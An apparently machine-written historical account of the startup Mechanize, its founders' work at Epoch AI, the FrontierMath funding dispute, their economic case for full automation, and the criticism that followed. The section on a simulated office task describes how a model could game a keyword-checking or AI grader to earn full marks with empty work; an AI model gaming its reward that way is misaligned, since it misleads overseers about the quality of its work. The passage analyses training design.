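# The founding of Mechanize and its launch in April 2025

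## Epoch AI and the three founders before April 2025

Mechanize, Inc. is a San Francisco startup that set out to build simulated workplaces for training AI models. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil announced it on 17 April 2025 and said its aim was "the full automation of the economy", meaning that machines would be able to do all the work people are now paid to do. Until then all three had worked at Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that has measured and forecast progress in AI since 2022. Much of the later dispute over the company was about its connection to Epoch, which had already published most of the founders' reasoning.

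Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by letting it attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that score well. The model makes these attempts in an RL environment, a simulated workplace with tasks and an automatic grader. An environment might consist of a copy of an accounting program, an instruction to reconcile two ledgers, and a script that checks the result. A benchmark, or eval, is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to measure what a model can do. In practice, the uses of environments and benchmarks can overlap, since a developer who can run a benchmark at will can also use the score to guide its research.

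### A forecasting institute and its funders

Seven researchers started Epoch in April 2022, with Jaime Sevilla as director and Besiroglu as associate director. In *Announcing Epoch*, they set out to determine when and how "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. They planned to collect data on trends in machine learning and use it in forecasting models from economics and statistics. Earlier that year they had published a dataset of training compute, the computation used to train a model, for more than 100 systems. Epoch later worked on the economics of growth and on benchmarks.

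Most of Epoch AI's money came from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. The grants listed in Epoch's *Our funding* add up to about $13.3 million between June 2022 and March 2025, with another $8.5 million in April 2025, the month Mechanize launched. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave $600,000 in January 2025. Epoch also did paid work for AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and, on a small scale, Anthropic.

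Many readers reasonably took Epoch for a safety organisation. Open Philanthropy has close ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources and that supplies much of the money and staff for AI safety. It filed its first grant to Epoch, of $1.96 million, under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" (Open Philanthropy, 2022, *Epoch — General Support*). Epoch's founders said they hoped to inform the decisions of grantmakers, policymakers and technical researchers, and they worked closely with the AI governance team at Rethink Priorities, a research group that also handled Epoch's finances. The staff, by then 13 people, wrote in Epoch AI's *2022 impact report* that they wanted to "enable better governance" of the transition to advanced AI. They also posted the report on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, with an appeal for funds.

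None of this committed Epoch to slowing AI down, or even to believing that AI was dangerous. A good forecast of when AI will take over office work is as useful to an investor as to a regulator. Epoch now describes itself as "decidedly neutral" on whether AI progress is good, says its staff are divided on the question, and accepts that some of its projects may speed AI up. But this wording is from its funding page, which Epoch revised as recently as October 2026, so it is weak evidence of what donors understood in 2022.

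### FrontierMath

The ambiguity caused problems at the turn of 2025. In November 2024, Epoch had announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of new, unpublished mathematics problems. Fortune (2025) reported that existing models scored under 2% on it. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model with a score of just over 25%. A revised version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's support the same day, which was the first public sign of the connection.

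In January an Epoch contractor set out the complaint in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate on AI risk takes place. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems. According to the post, many of them did not know that OpenAI was paying, and most assumed that the problems would stay with Epoch. Besiroglu replied in the comments that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians. He confirmed that OpenAI held a large part of the problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them.

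One commenter replied, "Get that agreement in writing". Others worried less about training than about testing. A laboratory with the whole benchmark in-house can test many small models and half-trained versions against it and keep whichever changes raise the score. On this view, mathematicians who believed they were helping to build a warning system had given OpenAI a target. One critic called it a betrayal of trust by an "apparently x-risk [existential risk] focused org". Another commenter guessed that informing the world about AI's progress was worth some acceleration, but still faulted Epoch for the secrecy.

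Epoch AI's formal response, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, is more precise than Besiroglu's comment and in places less flattering to the institute. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and it had the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch was holding back for independent tests. Besiroglu had written as though this holdout set already existed, but Epoch was still finalising it. He had also blamed the contract for Epoch's silence about its sponsor. The contract did require OpenAI's permission before Epoch could name the company publicly, but Epoch was free to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and had done so inconsistently. Epoch promised to disclose sponsorship and data access from the outset in future.

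Commenters also asked about a benchmark for computer use that Epoch was then developing. A staff member's best guess was that it would stay private and under Epoch's control, but they did not publicly commit to this. Tests of whether a model can operate ordinary software are closely related to what Mechanize would propose to build.

### The case for explosive growth

Besiroglu came to Epoch from the FutureTech laboratory at MIT, after leading strategy at the forecasting platform Metaculus and working at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Erdil was a researcher at Epoch interested in mathematics, economics and forecasting. He led work on GATE, a model of how spending on compute leads to automation, and discussed it on the Future of Life Institute's podcast shortly before Mechanize launched. Barnett, also a researcher at Epoch, had a computer science degree from Berkeley and wrote about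 AI timelines and wages.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), which Open Philanthropy helped to fund, is the fullest statement of the economic view that Mechanize rests on. Erdil and Besiroglu call growth explosive when world output in a year exceeds its previous peak by more than 30%. Their central observation is that labour is the one major input to production that an economy cannot increase by reinvesting its output, as it can with machines. If AI could substitute for workers, reinvestment could increase labour too.

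In the simplest version, output is Y = A·K^β, where A is productivity and K is everything that investment can buy, which would now include workers. The exponent β measures how much extra output comes from extra K. Research raises A, but ideas get harder to find, and the ratio λ/φ measures how much research effort still yields. If λ/φ + β exceeds 1, output grows faster than exponentially, because each round of investment produces a more than proportional return. Erdil and Besiroglu use a published estimate of 0.32 for λ/φ in the United States, so β only has to exceed 0.68. If doubling every input doubles output, β is 1, well above that threshold.

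They then assume no technological progress and ask whether a growing stock of digital workers would be enough for explosive growth. Assuming that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, they estimate that an equivalent AI worker would cost roughly $15,000 at the hardware prices of the time. Growth then passes 30% a year if the economy invests about a fifth of its output, an ordinary rate. They concede that with a brain estimate ten times higher, explosive growth looks unlikely until hardware gets cheaper.

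Another argument requires only partial automation. If people still had to do a tenth of tasks, and those tasks moderately held back the rest, output could rise a hundredfold. That growth would count as explosive unless it took much longer than a decade. The calculation assumes unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks. If AI could supply only nine times the present input, output would rise at most tenfold. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this argument their least robust.

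They weigh these against nine objections, including regulation, shortages of land and energy, slow automation and people's preference for human service. They judge five "unlikely" to block explosive growth and four "very unlikely". One of the five is misalignment, the failure of AI systems to do what people intend. Erdil and Besiroglu treat it as a limit on deployment, because growth may fall short if firms can't trust AI with a quarter of tasks. They conclude that explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not" if AI can do nearly all work. Their introduction makes a stronger claim, giving the same odds for the automation and the growth together. They warn against confidence either way, since the models have to run far outside the conditions that economists have observed.

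Growth of this kind need not raise wages. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) estimated about a one in three chance that human wages would fall below what a person needs to survive within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. Here AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means technology that can replace people in every task. In a competitive market, a wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which shrinks as the number of workers grows while land or equipment stays scarce. Faster innovation could offset this for many years, but Barnett expected innovation to run into physical limits eventually. He argued that even if people always have a comparative advantage in something, as critics usually reply, this guarantees them some gain from trade but not a wage that buys food. He added that dividends, welfare payments and charity could still keep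 people well off.

### Doubts about AI takeover

Three weeks before the launch, Erdil and Barnett spent much of an Epoch podcast, *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, on the standard case for AI takeover, which holds that a sufficiently powerful AI with goals unlike ours would seize control and destroy or disempower humanity. Erdil granted that a future population of AIs could easily wipe people out. But he said the United States or China could do the same to the inhabitants of North Sentinel Island, and they don't because the gain would be trivial and the damage to useful norms considerable. Barnett complained that the takeover literature ignores research on war, which mainly attributes wars to failed bargains and seldom to different values alone. Bargains fail because rivals disagree about who would win, cannot trust each other's promises, or refuse to trade something they hold sacred.

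They also doubted that "human values" refers to anything definite enough for an AI to share, because people differ so much. Barnett questioned the goal of keeping the future human, since people who are free to improve their minds and bodies would eventually stop being human in any familiar sense. Erdil considered the models of early 2025 more altruistic and careful than the median person and saw "no sign of any difficulty empirically" in aligning them.

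That last point carries less weight than they gave it, because those models could not have taken over anything. Erdil allowed that a theory might predict no evidence before the disaster, as with an earthquake forecast, but insisted that its believers should still become slightly less confident in it when nothing happens. That seems fair. Barnett's own work on wages reveals a different weakness in the argument from peaceful trade. If human labour becomes worth less than a meal, AIs have little to gain by trading for it, and people's safety would depend on property, law and the consequences of breaking norms. Erdil and Barnett think those would still protect people, but the history they cite concerns human societies, so it can support that belief only by analogy.

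### Timelines and ordinary work

The founders had different forecasts. In the podcast, Erdil's median estimate for sustained economic growth above 5% a year was about 35 years away, and Barnett's was 10 to 15. Erdil estimated that AI would be able to do any job that a person could do remotely in 30 years, down from his estimate of 40 in late 2023. The biggest reason for the change was the fast growth of AI companies' revenue. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, published nine days after the launch, Erdil (2025) gave about 20 years for the full automation of remote work but did not explain why this figure was shorter.

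Erdil estimated that remote-capable work earns about $20 trillion a year worldwide, then asked when the revenue of the chipmaker NVIDIA, a stand-in for the AI industry, would reach that level. It would take seven or eight years if revenue grew exponentially at a constant rate, but centuries if it kept to the straight line it had followed since early 2023. He assumed a path between the two and gave full automation within ten years a chance of around 30%.

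Erdil was cautious because of what models still could not do. Moravec's paradox is the observation that machines often struggle most with what people find effortless, and he thought it applied to planning, adapting and finishing dull tasks. Anthropic's model Claude had been trained on many walkthroughs of a Pokémon game and could explain each step, yet it took about 72 hours to get out of one cave.

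Shortly before leaving Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett made the commercial case for broad automation in an essay, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. Heads of AI companies expected the greatest gains to come from automated science, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had written of a "country of geniuses in a data center". Erdil and Barnett calculated that research and development had driven only about 20% of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988, and that the country spends some 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. They acknowledged that spillovers from research might make the 20% estimate too low, but wrote that even if research explained all productivity growth not due to added capital, extra labour would raise output about twice as much as research.

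They also did not expect science to be easier to automate than other work. They judged that abstract reasoning alone would suffice for only six of 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job. By the time AI could do the rest, they expected it to have already displaced ordinary workers on a large scale, in waves over years or decades. They therefore thought that, for the foreseeable future, AI companies would earn more from agents that can browse the internet, operate commercial software and do standard office tasks than from models that reason like Nobel laureates.

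## The announcement of 17 April 2025

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) set out a business plan based on this view in fewer than 300 words. Their new company would develop "virtual work environments, benchmarks, and training data" to "enable the full automation of the economy". Its simulations would cover everything people do at their jobs, including working with others and changing priorities when interrupted. The founders named no customers or first product. The announcement on the company's website is dated 17 April 2025, though some later articles give 2024 as the company's starting date.

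On X, Besiroglu promised "the full automation of all work", and Barnett wrote that the company was "focused on automating the whole economy". PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mechanize Aims for ‘Automation of All Work’* (2025) describes the company's wording as going "one step further" than Besiroglu's. It is hard to see how, since nothing in the economy is left to automate once machines can do all paid work. Read literally, "all work" is the broader phrase, because it includes unpaid cooking and childcare.

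The word "enable", which Besiroglu and the company used but Barnett left out, matters more because Mechanize was proposing to supply training material to AI developers, who would train the models. The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents* describes the company as training agents itself, but Mechanize explains on its website that it doesn't train models directly.

The product was also narrower than the goal, because a model can learn to use a computer in a simulated office, but not to fit a boiler or lift a patient. PYMNTS reported that Besiroglu had told TechCrunch the immediate focus was white-collar work.

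### The faults and the remedy

Barnett and colleagues wrote that AI models at the time were unreliable and couldn't carry out long plans "without going off the rails". The models also lacked "robust long-context capabilities", meaning that they lost track of material when a task involved a lot of it. They struggled with agency, the ability to pursue a goal through many steps without detailed instructions, and with multimodality, the ability to handle images, sound and screens as well as text.

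Erdil and Besiroglu gave examples on launch day in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who disclosed that he had invested in Mechanize. Erdil said that AI systems could not yet book a flight properly. He expected them to manage it by the end of 2025 but did not think it would matter much, because even travel agents spend little of their time booking flights. Patel objected that the rest of computer work consists of tasks like that one. Erdil answered that everything people do consists of simple movements too, and that combining them is the hard part. Besiroglu said he would change his mind substantially if a model could finish an arbitrary video game released after its training, with no guides.

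Their remedy was to let models practise. Erdil told Patel that many human skills have no good training data. The internet contains plenty of finished reports, for example, but few records of the messages, false starts and corrections that went into them.

Besiroglu's argument about compute also helps explain why the founders wanted new data. He estimated that AI had gained roughly one major ability every three years, over a decade in which the compute used for the largest models grew by nine or ten orders of magnitude. He thought that perhaps three or four more orders of magnitude were possible before the cost became a sizeable share of world output. At the same rate, that would yield about one more ability, but he suggested that models might still need several, including agency and coherence over very long tasks. A company that could teach models those abilities with less compute would have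 a valuable product.

In the same interview, Erdil raised a doubt that applies to this plan. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, had learned Go and chess by playing against itself, but researchers who tried the approach on mathematics had little success. He thought it "very possible" that the methods behind reasoning models would fail in the same way when developers tried them on agency. He also dismissed success at the strategy game StarCraft as evidence of general agency, because the game is so narrow. A simulated office is much richer than StarCraft, but a model could still master the simulation without becoming much better at real office work. Besiroglu was more hopeful and guessed that, in three to five years, the solution to agency might look fairly simple in hindsight. The founders expressed none of this uncertainty in the announcement, where they wrote that Mechanize "will produce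 the data and evals necessary for comprehensively automating work".

### An office task as an RL environment

On a later recruitment page, Mechanize compares one of its tasks to a take-home test an employer might give a programmer. AI companies use the same tasks for both training and measurement, so the "environments" and "benchmarks" in the launch text are largely the same product.

Suppose a model plays an assistant in the sales department of a fictional company. The prompt asks for a one-page report on March sales by region, due to the manager by five o'clock. The model has email, a chat program, a web browser and a spreadsheet, similar to the tools The Decoder lists in its account of Mechanize's simulated offices. Most of the figures are in email attachments, but the western region's are missing, so the model has to ask a simulated colleague for them.

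Then someone sends a corrected file for the northern region, and someone else asks for help with an unrelated presentation. At three o'clock, the manager brings the deadline forward to four. A model that follows its original plan will send the wrong figures and miss the deadline.

When the attempt ends, a script compares the results with a hidden answer key. It might award points like this:

| Result | Points |
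|---|---|
| Correct totals for the regions whose figures did not change | 40 |
| Corrected figure for the northern region | 20 |
| Report in the manager's inbox by four o'clock | 20 |
| A useful covering note on what changed | 20 |
| Confidential salary file attached by mistake | −30 |

The score serves as the reward in training. In one common method, the model attempts the task several times and the training algorithm compares each score with the average. If the average is 50, the algorithm makes the actions in an attempt that scores 80 more likely and those in an attempt that scores 20 less likely. Since each attempt gets only one score for what may be hundreds of clicks and messages, the algorithm can't identify which of them earned the points. The useful actions stand out over enough attempts, but each attempt at a long task takes a lot of computation.

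A script can check everything in this table except whether the covering note is useful, which depends on what the manager already knows and has time to read. If the script checks for the words "northern" and "corrected", the model can earn full marks with a note that contains little else. Human readers would judge better, but they are slow and disagree with one another, and training may require many thousands of judgements. A second language model could grade the notes, but the first might then learn to write whatever the second scores highly, such as long, confident notes.

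Much well-paid work is like the covering note, which is harder to grade than the totals. It may take years to learn whether a hiring decision or a business strategy was good. The request for help with the presentation has no obvious correct answer either. A good assistant might refuse, promise to help tomorrow or spend two minutes on it, and the designer has to decide which response earns points. Grading such work was probably the hardest technical problem in Barnett and colleagues' plan. They promised to cover "long-horizon tasks that lack clear criteria for success" but didn't explain how they would grade them.

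### Ordinary labour and "geniuses in a data center"

The founders were betting that "the lion's share of value from AI" would come from ordinary labour tasks rather than from "geniuses in a data center". Barnett repeated the contrast on X and called it "a big bet". Amodei had used the phrase about geniuses in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* to sum up what he meant by powerful AI.

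Amodei described a system more intelligent than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, which could run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. It could also use a keyboard, a mouse and the internet, take instructions from people and give instructions to them, and work alone for weeks as a capable employee would. Such a system could therefore do office work as well, and it would need most of the abilities that Mechanize wanted to teach. A company trying to build it would be a natural customer for RL environments.

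The two sides disagreed about the source of AI's value. Amodei attributed more than half of progress in biology to perhaps one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique. He thought such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. One of his examples was the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which came about 25 years after scientists had noticed the underlying mechanism in bacteria. If a cleverer researcher could have made the connection to gene editing in 1990, the delay was due to a shortage of intelligence.

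Erdil and Besiroglu told Patel that this way of thinking gives too much credit to ideas. Besiroglu compared the term "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion", when farming, transport, law and finance had all changed together. Erdil's example was the light bulb. Edison had to test many filaments to find one that worked in a product, then build power stations and run cables to people's homes. In the earlier essay for Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett had estimated that 1% more labour raises American output by about 0.6%, probably some five times the effect of 1% more research and development. They also pointed out that most of the benefit of research goes to people other than the company that pays for it.

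That last point makes the founders' case a good commercial one, since an employer who saves a salary keeps the money. The case is less convincing as a claim about all the value of AI. Amodei was writing largely about curing disease, and economic output is a poor measure of what a cure is worth to a patient. He also agreed that experiments, data, regulation and physical limits would hold intelligence back, at least at first, so he and the founders disagree less than the slogan suggests.

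They disagreed more about timing. Amodei thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. Erdil told Patel that he expected the full automation of remote work around 2045, and Besiroglu's estimate was about five years earlier. The bet matters less if such systems arrive sooner, because the same models would do both the research and the office work. Amodei was still using the phrase in January 2026, when he warned that a "country of geniuses in a data center" might be the most serious national security threat in a century, as Fortune (2026) reported.

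### The market figures

Barnett and colleagues called the market "absurdly large", writing that American workers are paid around $18 trillion a year and workers worldwide around $60 trillion. The American figure is too high if it refers to wages. Wages and salaries came to $12.4 trillion in 2024, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *National income* series. With benefits such as employers' pension contributions, employees received $15.0 trillion, according to the bureau's *Gross Domestic Income* series. The total gets near $18 trillion only with the income of self-employed people outside farming, which was just under $2.0 trillion in the bureau's series *Proprietors' income with inventory valuation and capital consumption adjustments*.

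| Measure of US labour income, 2024 | Total | Excess of the $18 trillion figure |
|---|---|---|
| Wages and salaries | $12.4 trillion | 45% |
| All employee compensation | $15.0 trillion | 20% |
| Compensation plus nonfarm self-employed income | $17.0 trillion | 6% |

The broadest measure reached $17.8 trillion in 2025, so the founders' number is defensible as a generous estimate of everything Americans earn by working. But that measure includes some income that self-employed people earn from assets, such as a shop or a van, rather than from their labour.

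The founders' global figure is harder to check. The International Labour Organization (ILO) estimated that workers received 52.3% of the world's income in 2024, down 1.6 percentage points in two decades, according to Dawn's *Labour income falls amid rising inequality* (2024). The ILO valued that fall at $2.4 trillion for 2024, according to Eco-Business' *Global labour income share declines putting upward pressure on inequality* (2024). If 1.6% of world income is $2.4 trillion, world income is $150 trillion and labour's share is about $78 trillion. But world output at market exchange rates was only roughly $110 trillion, so the ILO presumably adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries. At market rates, 52.3% comes to about $58 trillion, close to the founders' figure.

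PYMNTS, again citing TechCrunch, reported that Besiroglu had added up wages to get the company's total addressable market, which is the revenue it would have if it won every possible customer. This use of the figures is the bigger problem, because Mechanize's customers would be AI developers, who would pay for training material, not for labour.

A rough calculation shows how far a supplier's revenue could fall below $60 trillion. Erdil estimates that about $20 trillion of that total goes to work that people could do remotely. If AI took over all of this work at a quarter of the human wage, employers would pay AI companies $5 trillion a year. If those companies spent 2% of this on environments and similar data, the market for them would be $100 billion a year. A supplier with a tenth of that market would earn $10 billion a year, which would be exceptional for a startup but is one six-thousandth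 of $60 trillion.

Apart from Erdil's estimate, these inputs are invented, and the price of AI labour is the least certain. If competition pushed it down to 2.5% of the human wage, the supplier would earn $1 billion. When labour becomes cheap, most of the gain goes to whoever buys it. Today's wages may still understate the value of full automation to society because, as the founders could argue, it would make the economy many times larger. In the interview with Patel, Besiroglu discussed much smaller sums than the world's wages. He considered $100 billion in revenue for OpenAI quite likely and said that around $500 billion, which is less than 1% of the world's wages, would change his views considerably.

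### Abundance "as soon as possible"

The founders ended the announcement by saying that explosive growth was "likely to result from completely automating labor" and could bring "vast abundance", much higher living standards and goods that nobody can yet imagine. Erdil and Besiroglu had given explosive growth only about even odds in their 2023 paper.

They also wrote nothing about who would receive the abundance, although Barnett had recently warned that wages could fall below subsistence level. Besiroglu told Patel that he thought wages could stay high for a while and that the many Americans with houses and retirement accounts would do "enormously better", which offers little reassurance to people with neither. The founders, who had forecast the timing of automation at Epoch, were nevertheless proposing to speed it up, and their stated vision was to realise AI's potential "as soon as possible".

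### Investors and departures

The announcement originally named seven investors. *You Better Mechanize*, by thezvi, the pen name of the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces the list, as does LatestLY's *Mechanize*, a news report of 20 April:

- Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub
- Daniel Gross, who often invests with Friedman
- Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe
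- Dwarkesh Patel
- Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist
- Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic
- Marcus Abramovitch

The company's website now lists six investors and omits Dean, although a Mechanize job advertisement still online in June 2026 included him. The founders did not disclose how much anyone had invested. Dean and Douglas both worked for companies that might buy RL environments, and the founders were betting against an idea put forward by the head of Douglas's company.

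Barnett had already left Epoch, but the other two founders, Besiroglu and Erdil, would stay "for another month or so", according to a post by Erdil quoted in Fortune (Dyos, 2025, *A tech founder is getting skewered online*). Epoch reposted the announcement on X and wished the founders luck. The founders did not say in the announcement whether Mechanize would be able to use Epoch's unpublished benchmarks or data.

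## Press coverage and criticism, April to June 2025

TechCrunch covered the launch on Saturday 19 April and spoke to Besiroglu about jobs. Other outlets soon repeated the article's main points, and the descriptions of it below come from them. According to PYMNTS, TechCrunch called the response to the launch "brutal" and quoted an X user who expected the automation of most human labour to be a huge loss for most people.

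The quotation in PYMNTS matches the wording of a post by Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. thezvi reproduced more of the post, which began by praising the founders' work at Epoch. PYMNTS joined two of Aguirre's sentences and left out his other prediction, that automating labour would "contribute directly to intelligence runaway and disaster". The shortened quotation covers only his complaint about jobs, although he thought that job losses and runaway AI were inseparable.

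On 23 April, Dyos reported in Fortune that people online were ridiculing Besiroglu. He relied on X posts, the company's website and the TechCrunch interview because neither Mechanize nor Epoch responded immediately to his questions. He called Epoch an "industry watchdog", a label that made the founders' move from forecasting look like a sharper reversal than it was.

### Besiroglu's answer on jobs

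Besiroglu told TechCrunch that Mechanize would start with white-collar work. He said he expected wages to rise because people would be "more valuable in complementary roles that AI cannot perform", as Dyos quoted him. If wages fell instead, he said, people would still have income from rents, dividends and government welfare.

His argument about wages can hold while automation is incomplete. Suppose ten people each spend a week writing a report, and AI takes over nine-tenths of the work at almost no cost. They can now finish 100 reports a week. If customers will buy all 100 at the old price, each worker brings in ten times as much revenue and can probably ask for a raise. If customers still want only ten reports, one person can write them and the other nine lose their jobs, and if customers want 20, two people keep their jobs.

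In the Patel interview, Erdil and Besiroglu argued that people who lose their jobs could move into areas that are slower to automate, according to thezvi. Some historical evidence supports this. PYMNTS quoted the MIT economist David Autor, who pointed out that two centuries of mechanisation had taken people out of farming, manufacturing and heavy physical work while making their labour more valuable. But throughout that period, there was plenty of work that machines could not do.

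At 99% automation, the ten people in the example could finish 1,000 reports a week. At 100%, no people are needed, and an employer has no reason to pay a person more than it costs to run the machine. Wages could therefore rise for years and then collapse when the last tasks are automated. Full automation leaves no paid job that AI cannot do, so Besiroglu's reason for expecting higher wages applies only until his company succeeds. As thezvi objected, automation can create new jobs for people only until AI can take those jobs as soon as they appear.

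Some work might survive because customers want a person to do it. Even if a machine could conduct a funeral or play football perfectly well, people might still prefer to pay a person. Such work could even be well paid. In an economy 100 times the size of today's, spending 1% of income on human service would equal everything people spend now. Whether that would support billions of workers depends on how much customers valued having a person do the work, and the richest customers would be the owners of capital.

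Rents and dividends would do little for the many people who live almost entirely on wages. Redistribution could be cheap if explosive growth arrived. Wages are now a little over half of the world's income, so if output grew tenfold, a tax of just over 5% would replace them all. But governments would have to impose that tax to benefit people who could no longer strike, many of them in countries with no AI companies to tax.

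thezvi quoted a reply to the launch in which the researcher Jan Kulveit raised this problem of power. Kulveit thought pursuing full automation without a plan for "gradual disempowerment" was as unwise as pursuing superintelligence without a plan for alignment. Gradual disempowerment means people lose influence over economies and governments that no longer depend on their work. Welfare payments would keep them fed, but they would need some other way to make sure the payments continued.

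### The New York Times profile

The New York Times published Kevin Roose's profile of the company in the second week of June. It opened by recalling that technology executives once "had the decency to lie" about replacing workers (reprinted in The Star as *This AI company wants to take your job*, 2025). At an event in San Francisco, Besiroglu said that the company wanted a fully automated economy "as fast as possible", according to Tech Newsday's summary of the profile, *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* (2025).

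The company had by then chosen software engineering as its first field. It said it was working with leading AI developers but would not name them, citing confidentiality agreements. Tech Newsday also quoted a company blog post that defined success as AI that could take on nearly everything a person does at a computer. This target is narrower and more definite than "the full automation of the economy".

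Roose doubted that RL would work well for nontechnical jobs, where success is harder to measure, and he found the founders' pitch "strangely devoid of empathy". He also complained that Mechanize, like many companies in its field, offered no new policies for retraining workers or strengthening the safety net. The Algorithmic Bridge's *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job 'as Fast as Possible'* quotes these passages at length. A small startup can't write welfare law, so the lack of a policy programme is a minor fault. But the founders chose to hurry, which gives others less time to prepare.

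Besiroglu told Roose that AI would create "radical abundance", which could pay for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The New Republic's *The Left-Wing Policy That AI Evangelists Suddenly Love* (2025) quotes the promise and argues that the AI industry likes basic income "for all the wrong reasons". In April, Besiroglu had put more emphasis on higher wages. A basic income large enough to give laid-off workers a high standard of living would matter most if wages did not rise.

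When asked whether automating all labour was ethical, Barnett said that a much wealthier society "just outweighs the downsides of people losing their jobs". He was comparing total gains with total losses. If one investor gains $10 million and nine workers lose salaries of $50,000, the group is $9.55 million richer overall, but nine of its ten members are poorer. Barnett's argument works only if the investor compensates the workers or if we accept their losses, and Mechanize could not promise that compensation.

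The Algorithmic Bridge supported automating miserable jobs as long as the people doing them ended up better off. It doubted that a company dependent on investors could put those people first, and suspected that the slogan was meant for investors. It also said Mechanize had "no real shot at taking anyone's job".

### Whether Mechanize speeds up dangerous AI

Many in the AI safety community worried less about unemployment than about the existential risk from powerful AI. Holly Elmore is executive director of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. She told Besiroglu that his plan was "the opposite of keeping the world safe from powerful AI" and called him a traitor, Dyos reported. Adam Scholl, in a reply that thezvi reproduced, considered Besiroglu's aim one of the most harmful anyone could pursue. He asked whether Besiroglu was unworried about existential risk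 or thought faster progress would somehow reduce it.

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a more technical reason for concern. He expected autonomy to be the last part of AGI to arrive, and Mechanize was proposing to teach it to models. He also thought that evals strongly influenced what AI laboratories chose to work on. Months earlier, he had warned that people who published evals for automated AI research to raise the alarm about it were doing much the same things as someone trying to accelerate it.

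Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, disagreed. He wanted developers to put more effort into specialised AI and less into general superintelligence, and he saw Mechanize as a step in that direction. Ngo replied that he had rarely heard a company pitch a less specialised product. The launch text supports Ngo, since the skills it describes, such as coordinating with colleagues and changing plans after an interruption, are useful in almost any job, including AI research. One of the company's investors nevertheless defended it on grounds similar to Ó hÉigeartaigh's, writing on the EA Forum that he worried far more about "geniuses in a data center" than about economically useful AI. But the developers trying to build such systems were also Mechanize's likely customers.

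Other commenters doubted that the company would make much difference. One wrote that startups with enormous ambitions appear all the time and usually fail, and that companies as large as Tesla and Alphabet were already trying to automate labour. This is a reasonable first guess about any startup, but it is less reassuring about a supplier, because several laboratories could train models on the same successful environments. The founders could not rely on this defence either, because it implies that the company would also be too small to speed up the abundance.

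Barnett instead defended acceleration itself. On 31 May 2025, Leong called Mechanize "even more irresponsible" for starting with software engineering, in *Chris Leong's Quick takes*, an EA Forum thread he began in 2019 (Leong, 2019). Critics feared that automating this work would lead to a software singularity, in which AI systems rapidly improve the software behind AI without needing much more hardware. Barnett replied the same day that he thought this unlikely, and that programming mattered mainly because it made up a large and growing share of white-collar pay. He added that he would probably support the work even if he expected a singularity, because faster AI would bring medical and economic benefits to people alive today without predictably causing enough harm to outweigh them.

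Leong compared this to "picking up pennies in front of a steamroller". Invented numbers can illustrate the disagreement. Suppose that getting powerful AI a year earlier adds one chance in 1,000 of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people. That is eight million expected deaths. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI could prevent a fifth of those deaths, having it a year earlier would save 12 million lives. Barnett's argument holds on these figures, but it fails if the added risk is two in 1,000, or if the calculation includes the generations who would never be born. Nobody knows the added risk nearly that precisely.

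In thezvi's view, accelerating practical automation could make sense if superintelligence was as far off as the founders believed, but if it was near, Mechanize would leave less time to make it safe. Barnett's reply suggests that a shorter forecast would have changed his mind only if he also believed that the harm would be large and predictable.

Leong suspected that money had influenced the founders and wrote that the main reason not to wait was the chance to cash in on the AI boom. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, called this "a clear strawman", since Barnett had given other reasons. But Greenblatt found it implausible that Mechanize was the best altruistic choice, even for someone who shared the founders' views. Derek Shiller had argued more generally in April that if optimists about AI can easily find lucrative work that depends on staying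 optimistic, the difference in rewards will distort the debate even when everyone is honest.

### Safety money and the founders' views

The charge of betrayal depended on what the founders owed Epoch's supporters. A forum user called harfe summed up the grievance by saying that money EA might have spent fighting malaria had gone to Epoch because AI might kill everyone, and that three people from Epoch had now started a company that might make that outcome more likely. Harfe put Epoch's funding from Open Philanthropy at $9 million, which was too low.

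Leong called the launch a "massive burning of the commons", using "the commons" to mean trust. He argued that a forecasting institute benefits from employing people who disagree about the risks and from outsiders sharing what they know. If its researchers use that knowledge to speed up AI, outsiders will share less and the institute will become warier of hiring sceptics. He also predicted that Epoch would find it harder to raise money. Open Philanthropy's grant in the month of the launch came too early to test this prediction.

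The main reply was that the founders had never pretended to agree with their critics. Tao Lin had talked to all three over several years and found that they discussed safety in good faith but never seemed opposed to acceleration. "I don't feel betrayed," he wrote. Besiroglu told Ngo that the founders had not been part of the AI safety community. Ngo partly accepted this but maintained that they had benefited from that community enough for his criticism to apply.

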